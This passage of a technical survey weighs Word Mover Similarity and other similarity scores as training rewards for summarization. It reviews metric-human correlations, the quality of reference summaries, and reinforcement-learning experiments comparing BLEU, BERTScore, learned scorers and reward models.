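| SMS | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

With so few systems, two unrelated rankings would give a tau above 0.35 or below -0.35 about one time in twenty. None of MoverScore's four values is that far from zero, but SMS's values for consistency and, just barely, fluency are.

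The result for consistency is less impressive than it looks because SMS, like WMS, never uses the article and so has no direct way to check facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that such correlations arise because most of these models copy a lot, and copied text is usually accurate. The results for density fit this explanation, since density ranks the systems at least as well as SMS on all four qualities. A reward may therefore appear to favour accurate summaries only because it favours copying.

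This study did not include plain WMS. Its figures are also system-level and use ten more references per article than training normally has, so summary-level values for a reward with one reference are probably lower.

*SummEval* also raises doubts about the human ratings used in such comparisons. Five crowd workers rated the same summaries as the experts, and their average ratings had about zero correlation with the experts'. A clear summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover got 5.0 for all four qualities from the experts and between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd. Even the experts agreed poorly until they reviewed the cases where they differed. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites work from 2021 that found wide confidence intervals for the correlations between summarization scores and human ratings.

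### Do scores still agree about good summaries?

Training is supposed to produce better summaries than those used to validate the score. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the TAC summaries are mediocre by later standards, so a high correlation on them is weak evidence that the score tracks human judgements of better summaries.

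There were no human ratings for better summaries, so Peyrard checked whether automatic scores agreed with each other. A genetic algorithm assembled summaries from article sentences, keeping and recombining the summaries that did best on a given score. It did this for five scores and produced about 160,000 summaries. Peyrard kept those that beat LexRank, an older program that selects sentences, on at least one score.

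One of the five was ROUGE-WE, a form of ROUGE that uses word embeddings to give credit for similar words. Its tau with ROUGE-2 was 0.64 on the competition summaries but 0.02 on the top ones, and its tau with ROUGE-L fell from 0.46 to -0.25. If two scores rank summaries differently, at least one of them must differ from the human ranking.

The selection rule probably exaggerates the effect. Suppose two scores are unrelated and we keep only the summaries that score high on at least one. Any summary we keep that has a low first score must have a high second score, so the two scores are negatively correlated within this group.

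Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) raise a second objection in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They divided each article's summaries into a low, middle and top third by average score and found that metrics disagreed within every third. Similar summaries are hard to rank, whether they are good or bad. The table gives tau between MoverScore and ROUGE-1.

| Data | All summaries | Low third | Middle third | Top third |
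|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The score agrees least with human judgements in the top third for CNN/Daily Mail but most in the top third for TAC, so the width of the range seems to affect agreement more than how high the range is.

This answers the criticism that the metrics fail specifically on good text, but it does little to support using them as rewards. Samples from one model for the same article usually lie in a narrow range from the start of training. Suppose their WMS varies half as much as it did across Clark and colleagues' whole collection. The standard correction for a restricted range, which assumes a linear relationship, would then lower a correlation of 0.18 to 0.09 and the chance of a correct choice to 53%.

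### Shared topic or shared information

Two summaries can share most of their words and still report different events, as "Police shot the man" and "The man shot police" do.

*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) measured how much of a summary's score comes from matches between phrases that say the same thing. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both pair words in the summary with words in the reference, so each pair can be checked against the matching phrases that experts had already marked in the TAC data. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore came from such phrases.

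They also sorted the pairs by grammar. On CNN/Daily Mail, nouns, verbs and other topic words accounted for 75% of ROUGE-1 and 59% of BERTScore. Matches that included a verb together with its subject or object, which come closer to showing who did what, accounted for 7% and 3%. Stop words made up much of the rest. WMS drops stop words, which removes one source of meaningless credit, but with fixed embeddings it doesn't capture which noun goes with which verb.

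Deutsch and Roth had only indirect evidence for ten other scores, including MoverScore. MoverScore's correlation was 0.79 with ROUGE-1 and 0.61 with the Pyramid score, an expert count of shared facts. ROUGE-1's correlation with the Pyramid score was 0.59, so MoverScore tracks shared information about as well as ROUGE-1's word counting does. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two scores work in the same way, and they didn't test WMS.

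Their last result helps explain why topic matching can look so good in validation studies. When they scored the TAC 2008 summaries on noun phrases alone, the system-level correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE. Bad systems often miss the topic, so matching topics is enough to rank systems. But samples from a competent model will nearly all be on topic. They differ in whether they get the events right, which is where the score is weakest. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) makes the same criticism of matching scores, including Zhao and colleagues', and proposes checking whether a summary can answer questions written from the reference.

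### When the model writes better than the reference

Every score in this section except density assumes that the reference is a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues' ratings cast doubt on that assumption for CNN/Daily Mail, as did those of Fabbri and colleagues' experts, who rated the references alongside the machine summaries on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
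|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Chen and Bansal's system (2018) | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| BART (2019) | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The pointer-generator, which is similar in design to the model Clark and colleagues trained, and Chen and Bansal's system, which Jangra and colleagues adapted, both wrote less relevant summaries than the references. In 2019, then, a model could still learn something about choosing content by writing more like the references. BART was already better than the references on all four qualities, so moving a model like that closer to the reference's wording risks making its summaries worse.

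One reference summary in the study ends with an instruction to click for the latest Manchester United news. Others run bullet points together without connecting them. These flaws recur across the collection, so they don't cancel out over many articles, and a model can learn them.

Better references are possible. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers summarized news articles as if for a newsletter, and crowd workers rated their summaries much higher than the original references. *References Matter* (2025) used 48 documents from 12 genres, each with five summaries written by people following careful guidelines. Three graduate students rated these and summaries by four language models without knowing which were which. Even these carefully written references were at best level with the summaries by Claude 3.5, a model that is now several generations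 old. The human summaries averaged 4.54 for coherence and 4.22 for relevance, and Claude 3.5's averaged 4.75 and 4.26.

The same study tested how well ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with those ratings for individual model summaries. The correlations were weak or absent, and generally lower than for the older systems in *SummEval*. Adding references improved the correlations for the older systems but not for the language models. None of the five scores is based on moving words through embedding space, but BERTScore is closely related to WMS.

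Part of the difficulty is that good summaries of the same article differ so much. When the researchers scored each human summary in *SummEval* against the other human summaries of the same article, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. ROUGE-1 varied by an average of about 35 points among the human summaries of one article, and by less than 20 among all the models' summaries. A sample's reward therefore depends heavily on who wrote the reference.

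Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tested whether scores predict what a particular reader wants. Twenty people, including researchers, nurses and students, asked questions from their own work and compared summaries that Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had written of scientific abstracts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ROUGE-1 scored 0.08 and BERTScore scored -0.03 over 420 comparisons. The readers picked DeepSeek in 73% of the first-round comparisons between the two models, so they weren't choosing at random.

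This is a hard test for scores that need a reference, because the study had no reference summaries and used the titles of the retrieved papers instead. Language models used as judges didn't need the titles and still did no better than chance, so poor references can't be the whole explanation. The readers' needs differed, and a general quality score may be the wrong tool for predicting them.

### Whether a weak correlation can guide training

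One optimistic reading is that a small advantage adds up over the many comparisons a model learns from. If the score picks the better summary 56% of the time, 1,000 independent comparisons will give about 560 correct choices, nearly four standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. One pass through the CNN/Daily Mail training data provides 287,229 comparisons.

On a pessimistic reading, the errors are systematic. Optimization would then find and reinforce whatever raises the score, as in reward hacking, so more comparisons would make the problem worse.

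A simple model shows what separates the two. Write the reward as

$$R = cQ + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,E$$

where Q is quality as readers judge it and E is everything else that affects the score. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated in the starting model's summaries. The correlation between reward and quality is then c. For c = 0.18, the weight on E is 0.98.

If E is pure luck, such as which of two synonyms an editor happened to choose, the model can't learn to produce it, so its effect averages out and training raises only Q. If E is a habit the model can learn, such as packing in topic words or imitating clumsy bullet points, training raises E about 5.5 times as strongly as Q. The correlation is 0.18 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from a study like Clark and colleagues'.

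There is a mathematical reason to expect some improvement at the start even in the second case. When a strong KL penalty (weight β) keeps the model close to its starting point, the change in average quality for an article is approximately

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[Q] \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(R, Q)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is taken over the starting model's summaries of that article. If it is positive on average, however small, a little training helps. This holds only near the starting point, because the covariance changes as the model's summaries change, and readers who don't mind slightly more of E may still object to a lot of it.

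The two readings may therefore describe different stages of the same training run. The judges preferred Clark and colleagues' mover-trained models to their ROUGE-L model. This fits the early stage, because training had moved the summaries only slightly closer to the references. The later stage would look like Stiennon and colleagues' results for ROUGE.

There is less reason to expect WMS to track quality for a current language model, because nearly all of its samples are fluent and on topic and contain few of the obvious errors that WMS can detect. If the references are worse than the samples, the covariance between WMS and quality could even be negative from the start of training.

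Someone planning to train on WMS could measure its agreement with human judgements directly. They would sample two summaries per article from the model, ask people to choose the better one without seeing the reference, and count how often WMS scores that one higher. About 550 articles would give an 80% chance of detecting a true agreement rate of 56%. They would need to repeat the test with new samples during training, because agreement on the starting model's summaries is weak evidence of agreement on the summaries the model writes later.

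## Choosing between this reward and other rewards

A text generator can be trained with at least six kinds of reward: scores that count shared words, Word Mover Similarity (WMS), BERTScore, small scorers trained on ratings, large reward models, and language models prompted to act as judges. No published experiment seems to compare all six. There are no results for WMS on current language models, so the best guide is how the most similar rewards, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, have performed against rewards learned from ratings.

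### What each reward needs and how it fails

| Reward | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, BLEU | A reference for every prompt | Scores a good paraphrase too low |
| WMS | A reference, word embeddings | Misses word order and single wrong words |
| BERTScore | A reference, a pretrained network | Can reward repeated words |
| Small trained scorer | Thousands of ratings, sometimes also a reference | Unreliable on texts unlike its training examples |
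| Large reward model | Tens of thousands of human preferences, much more computing | Can favour long answers |
| Language model as judge | A capable model, a good prompt | Changes its scores with the prompt |

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports how long several of these rewards take to score a single answer. A fast version of BLEU took 0.8 milliseconds, a reward model with 8 billion parameters took 39, and one with 27 billion took 73. One pass through the CNN/Daily Mail training data, with eight summaries per article, requires 2.3 million scores. At these speeds, that would take about half an hour with BLEU and 25 hours with the smaller reward model, though the reward model would take less time if it scored many answers at once. With fixed embeddings, WMS doesn't run a neural network, so its slowest step is solving the linear program.

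References used to be expensive, but a language model can now write them cheaply. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to 50,000 prompts, about half a cent each. Ratings still take people's time, although one of the earliest learned rewards for summaries needed surprisingly few ratings.

### Early alternatives for summarization

Clark and colleagues trained on WMS in 2019. The same year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) tested BERTScore as a reward on CNN/Daily Mail and a collection of news headlines. The baseline was trained on ROUGE-L plus the likelihood loss. On CNN/Daily Mail, 67% of the baseline's five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 22% for a model trained on BERTScore alone. Judges found the BERTScore model's news summaries more relevant than the baseline's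 in 49% of comparisons and less relevant in 39%, and they preferred its fluency by 54% to 32%.

The baseline was unusually repetitive because the researchers chose not to block repeated phrases during generation. Even so, this evidence is better than the evidence for WMS, because the judges could see the article, which Clark and colleagues' judges couldn't, and the model stayed readable without a likelihood term in its loss.

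In the same year, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*) learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. A small network on top of BERT scores each summary using the article, without a reference, and is trained to give the better-rated summary of each pair a higher score. Its summary-level Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.505, compared with 0.274 for ROUGE-L and 0.329 for the best score based on sentence embeddings. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.18 that Clark and colleagues found for WMS, because Clark and colleagues left out the human-written summaries and ranked all the others together.

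Böhm and colleagues then used their reward to train Chen and Bansal's sentence extractor, which Jangra and colleagues later trained with generalized WMS. Three raters scored summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. Summaries averaged 1.75 with ROUGE-L as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward, which produced the higher-rated summary for 15 of the articles. The ROUGE-L score was lower with the learned reward, at 37.5 compared with 38.5. The test was small, and the version trained with the learned reward also had a rule that kept its summaries from running much longer than the reference. But Jangra and colleagues collected no ratings, so for this extractor the evidence for the learned reward is stronger.

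*Abstractive summarization with deep reinforcement learning using semantic similarity rewards* (Beken Fikri, Oflazer and Yanıkoğlu, 2023) deals with Turkish text, where word matching is especially unreliable because words take many endings. Two of its example sentences both mean roughly "I want to call the embassy" but share only one word, and even "embassy" has a different ending in each. Fixed embeddings help only if they include each form of a word and place the forms close together.

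Their reward comes from a BERT model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. On 50 summaries, its Spearman correlation with average human ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore and 0.35 for ROUGE-L. With so few summaries, each figure could easily be off by 0.1. Training on a mixture of this reward and the likelihood loss raised the similarity scores, but this is to be expected because similarity was the reward.

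### A similarity reward that made a model worse

Two experiments from 2025 tested similarity rewards on more recent language models and seem to contradict each other, although they share an author.

In the first, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They took prompts and references from three datasets. ELI5 has questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions a language model wrote for them, and Alpaca has answers written by an older OpenAI model.

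They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and with PrefBERT, their own 150-million-parameter scorer. PrefBERT takes the reference and the generated answer together and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, converting each rating s to (s - 1)/4. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers to new questions from the same collections, also from 1 to 5.

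| Training | ELI5, 1.5B model | LongForm, 1.5B model | Alpaca, 1.5B model | All, 1.5B model | All, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.66 | 1.98 | 3.04 | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| PrefBERT reward | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Large reward model | 4.13 | 3.12 | 3.88 | 3.79 | 3.99 |
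| Likelihood training | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Both similarity rewards made the smaller model much worse and the larger one slightly worse. PrefBERT did almost as well as a reward model 20 times its size.

Four of the researchers also rated answers from the 3B models without knowing which model had written them. They saw no decline from training with the similarity rewards. The starting model averaged 3.21, compared with 3.23 for BERTScore and 3.31 for ROUGE-L. PrefBERT's average is given as 3.36, but this must contain a mistake, because its averages for the three collections are all 3.5 or higher. The model trained with the large reward model averaged only 2.55. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 before training, and the raters disliked the padding that GPT-4 had apparently rewarded. Nobody rated the 1.5B models by hand, so the evidence for the large decline comes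 only from GPT-4.

### A similarity reward that worked

Chang and colleagues first tested how well BLEU agrees with people. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and had several language models write references. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the answer that the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 65.1% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 77.6% according to its detailed results. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is close to the reward model by either figure.

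BLEU can do this because matching words often reflect a correct format or fact. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score gave the correct figure, 6.1 billion, while the other gave the wrong number in English.

This test is still easier than what a reward has to do in training, because the two answers came from different chatbots. Summarization also made up only about 2% of the Chatbot Arena prompts sorted by task.

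They then trained three models with GRPO, starting from versions that hadn't been through their developers' instruction training. They first gave the Llama model a round of likelihood training so that it could handle chat prompts. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, scored from 0 to 100 by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
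| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Likelihood training, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood training, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction training | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama. The random reward helped little or not at all, so the gains came from BLEU and not just from running GRPO. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers by hand and judged the BLEU-trained model's answer as good as or better than that of the model trained with the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

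However, likelihood training on the same references for the same number of steps did better than using BLEU as the reward on both Qwen models. So with good references, reinforcement learning on a similarity score may not be worth the extra work, though it did make the 7B model's answers shorter, less repetitive and more factual than a single pass of likelihood training did.

### Why the results differ

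The best clue comes from likelihood training on the references, which both studies also tried. It lowered the scores of both of Li and colleagues' models and raised those of all three of Chang and colleagues' models, so writing more like the references hurt scores in the first study and helped in the second. Rewarding BLEU, ROUGE-L or BERTScore also pushes a model towards its references, and it moved the scores in the same direction as likelihood training.

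The pattern also appears within the first study. The casual Reddit answers in ELI5 lowered the 1.5B model's score the most, by 1.43 points with likelihood training and 1.27 with BERTScore. On Alpaca, the score fell by 0.11 and 0.39 points, respectively.

Whether references help depends on how good the model already is. Before training, the 7B model in the second study sometimes ignored the prompt entirely. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, it produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. Almost any sensible reference is better than that, and the difference is large enough for even BLEU to measure. The models in the first study had already learned to follow instructions. The second study does not show that BLEU would improve such a model, since the BLEU-trained 7B model still scored 6.6 points below the developer's own version.

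The choice of prompts also mattered. Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the 7B model scored 45.3 when trained on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, the last being slightly below its score before training. A similarity reward seems to help most when the model's answers are badly wrong, and to help little once they are roughly right. Li and colleagues did not select prompts by difficulty.

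A strong model doesn't always write suitable references. Training on the same 1,000 hard prompts gave a score of 42.4 with references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 34.6 with references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, although users ranked Gemini higher at the time. Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, but the model being trained could write at most 512. BLEU penalizes short answers, so the model was probably learning mostly about length. WMS has no length penalty, but a summary can't match the word shares of a reference that covers far more material.

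BERTScore doesn't explain the conflict. With five references per prompt, Chang and colleagues got 44.2 with BERTScore as the reward, the same as with BLEU. The two studies also used different benchmarks and judges, but the different judges are unlikely to explain why likelihood training helped in one study and hurt in the other.

PrefBERT is harder to explain this way, because it compared answers with the same poor references and still raised the scores. Perhaps it learned to recognize a good answer and uses the reference only to check the content. It may also have learned what judges rate highly. After training with PrefBERT, 81% of the 3B model's answers contained formatting such as headings and lists, up from 29%. One could test how much PrefBERT relies on the reference by pairing each answer with the wrong reference and measuring how far the score falls.

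It makes sense to check the quality of the references before using WMS as a reward. The CNN/Daily Mail references are already worse than BART's summaries, so training a current model on WMS with them would resemble the experiment that failed. A short run of likelihood training on the references can test them with little compute. If people like the model's summaries less afterwards, rewarding similarity to the same references will probably make the summaries worse too.

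### Training without references

*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* replaces the reference with the model's other samples. Each of the G outputs in a group earns its average similarity to the group:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Here u is any similarity between 0 and 1. The experiments used BLEURT, but WMS would also work. Each output's similarity to itself is 1 under WMS, which adds the same amount to every reward and so doesn't affect the advantages. A group of eight outputs would need 28 distances instead of the eight needed with a reference.

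On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, although training used no reference summaries. A Mistral model improved only from 0.231 to 0.247, and the two smallest Qwen2 models got worse. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* includes no human ratings of the summaries.

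The method relies on the most common answer being a good one. Suppose five of eight summaries of a factory fire cover the lost jobs and three cover the cause. If the distance is 1 between summaries on the same subject and 5 between summaries on different subjects, the average exp(-WMD) is 0.31 for each of the five and 0.22 for each of the three. Training then makes summaries about the lost jobs even more common. This is useful when the minority summaries are mistakes, but it also removes good alternatives and reinforces any error that most samples share.

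The model can also grade its own samples, but this worked poorly for summaries. The Llama model's ROUGE score fell to 0.254, below even the 0.329 it got with random rewards. In translation, self-grading did nearly as well as rewarding agreement among samples, but a different grading prompt lowered the average COMET score from 0.707 to 0.465.

*Efficient and Interpretable Compressive Text Summarisation with Unsupervised Dual-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the transport calculation but measures the distance from the article to the summary. The reward is 1 minus this distance, plus a language model's fluency score, which has twice the weight. One network picks sentences from the article, and another deletes words from them.

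Unlike WMS, this reward uses the article, so an invented name lowers the reward if nothing in the article is close to it. But a copy of the entire article has a distance of 0, so the length has to be fixed in advance. The reward also favours whatever the article mentions most often, which may not be what a reader most needs to know.

On CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, the sentence picker got the same ROUGE scores as taking the first sentences of each article. Tang and colleagues concluded that it had learned to pick those sentences. They make a respectable summary of a news story, but selecting them doesn't require reinforcement learning. Deleting words afterwards lowered the scores on both collections.

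The transport plan is a useful by-product because it shows where each word's mass went. In one example, mass from "debt" in the article moved to "bankruptcy" and "loans" in the summary. WMS also produces a transport plan, so a researcher can see why a summary scored badly, which is much harder with a reward model.

### Judges, reward models and older metrics

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics are solving the same problem without reading each other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. *BLEUBERI*, for example, cites many earlier studies that used BLEU as a reward, but none of the 2019 studies that trained summarization models on WMS, BERTScore or human ratings.

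Gehrmann also ran two tests to show the drawbacks of this separation. The first used pairs of translations that are hard to tell apart, from a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better translation more often than GPT-4o when the translations were into German (68% against 61%) or Chinese (86% against 80%). For translations into English, GPT-4o did better, with 71% from German and 77% from Chinese, while CometKiwi got 59% for both.

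The second test matters more for summaries because it was about whether the article supports the summary, which WMS can't check. A metric trained for this purpose had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while language models used as judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.42 and 0.50. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on judgements from the same collection, and newer models may have closed the gap. The two strongest judges agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73%. The two judges probably share some mistakes, so averaging several judges may help less than it seems.

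For a narrow task, a small metric trained on that task can be a better reward than a general judge. Gehrmann doesn't want the two fields to merge completely, because a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

### Matching the reward to the conditions

WMS makes most sense when good references exist, wording varies a lot, nobody has collected ratings, and the researcher wants to see which words produced each score. Even then, BERTScore is better supported by evidence, and likelihood training on the same references is the first thing to try. The recommendations below are judgements based on these experiments, since no study has tested all the options under the same conditions.

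| Conditions | Reward to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Good references, and a model that often misses the task | BLEU or BERTScore | Compare with likelihood training |
| Good references with varied wording, no ratings, little computing power | WMS | Penalize drift from the starting model |
| References worse than the model's own texts | A reward model or a scorer trained on ratings | Watch the length of the outputs |
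| A few thousand ratings of similar texts | A small trained scorer | Collect new ratings as the model changes |
| A task with its own trained metric, such as translation | That metric | Check its accuracy in the language concerned, and grade with a different one |
| No references or ratings, but a competent model | Agreement among samples | Look for shared errors and loss of variety |
| Factual accuracy matters most | A check against the article, plus any of the above | Have people read a sample next to the articles |
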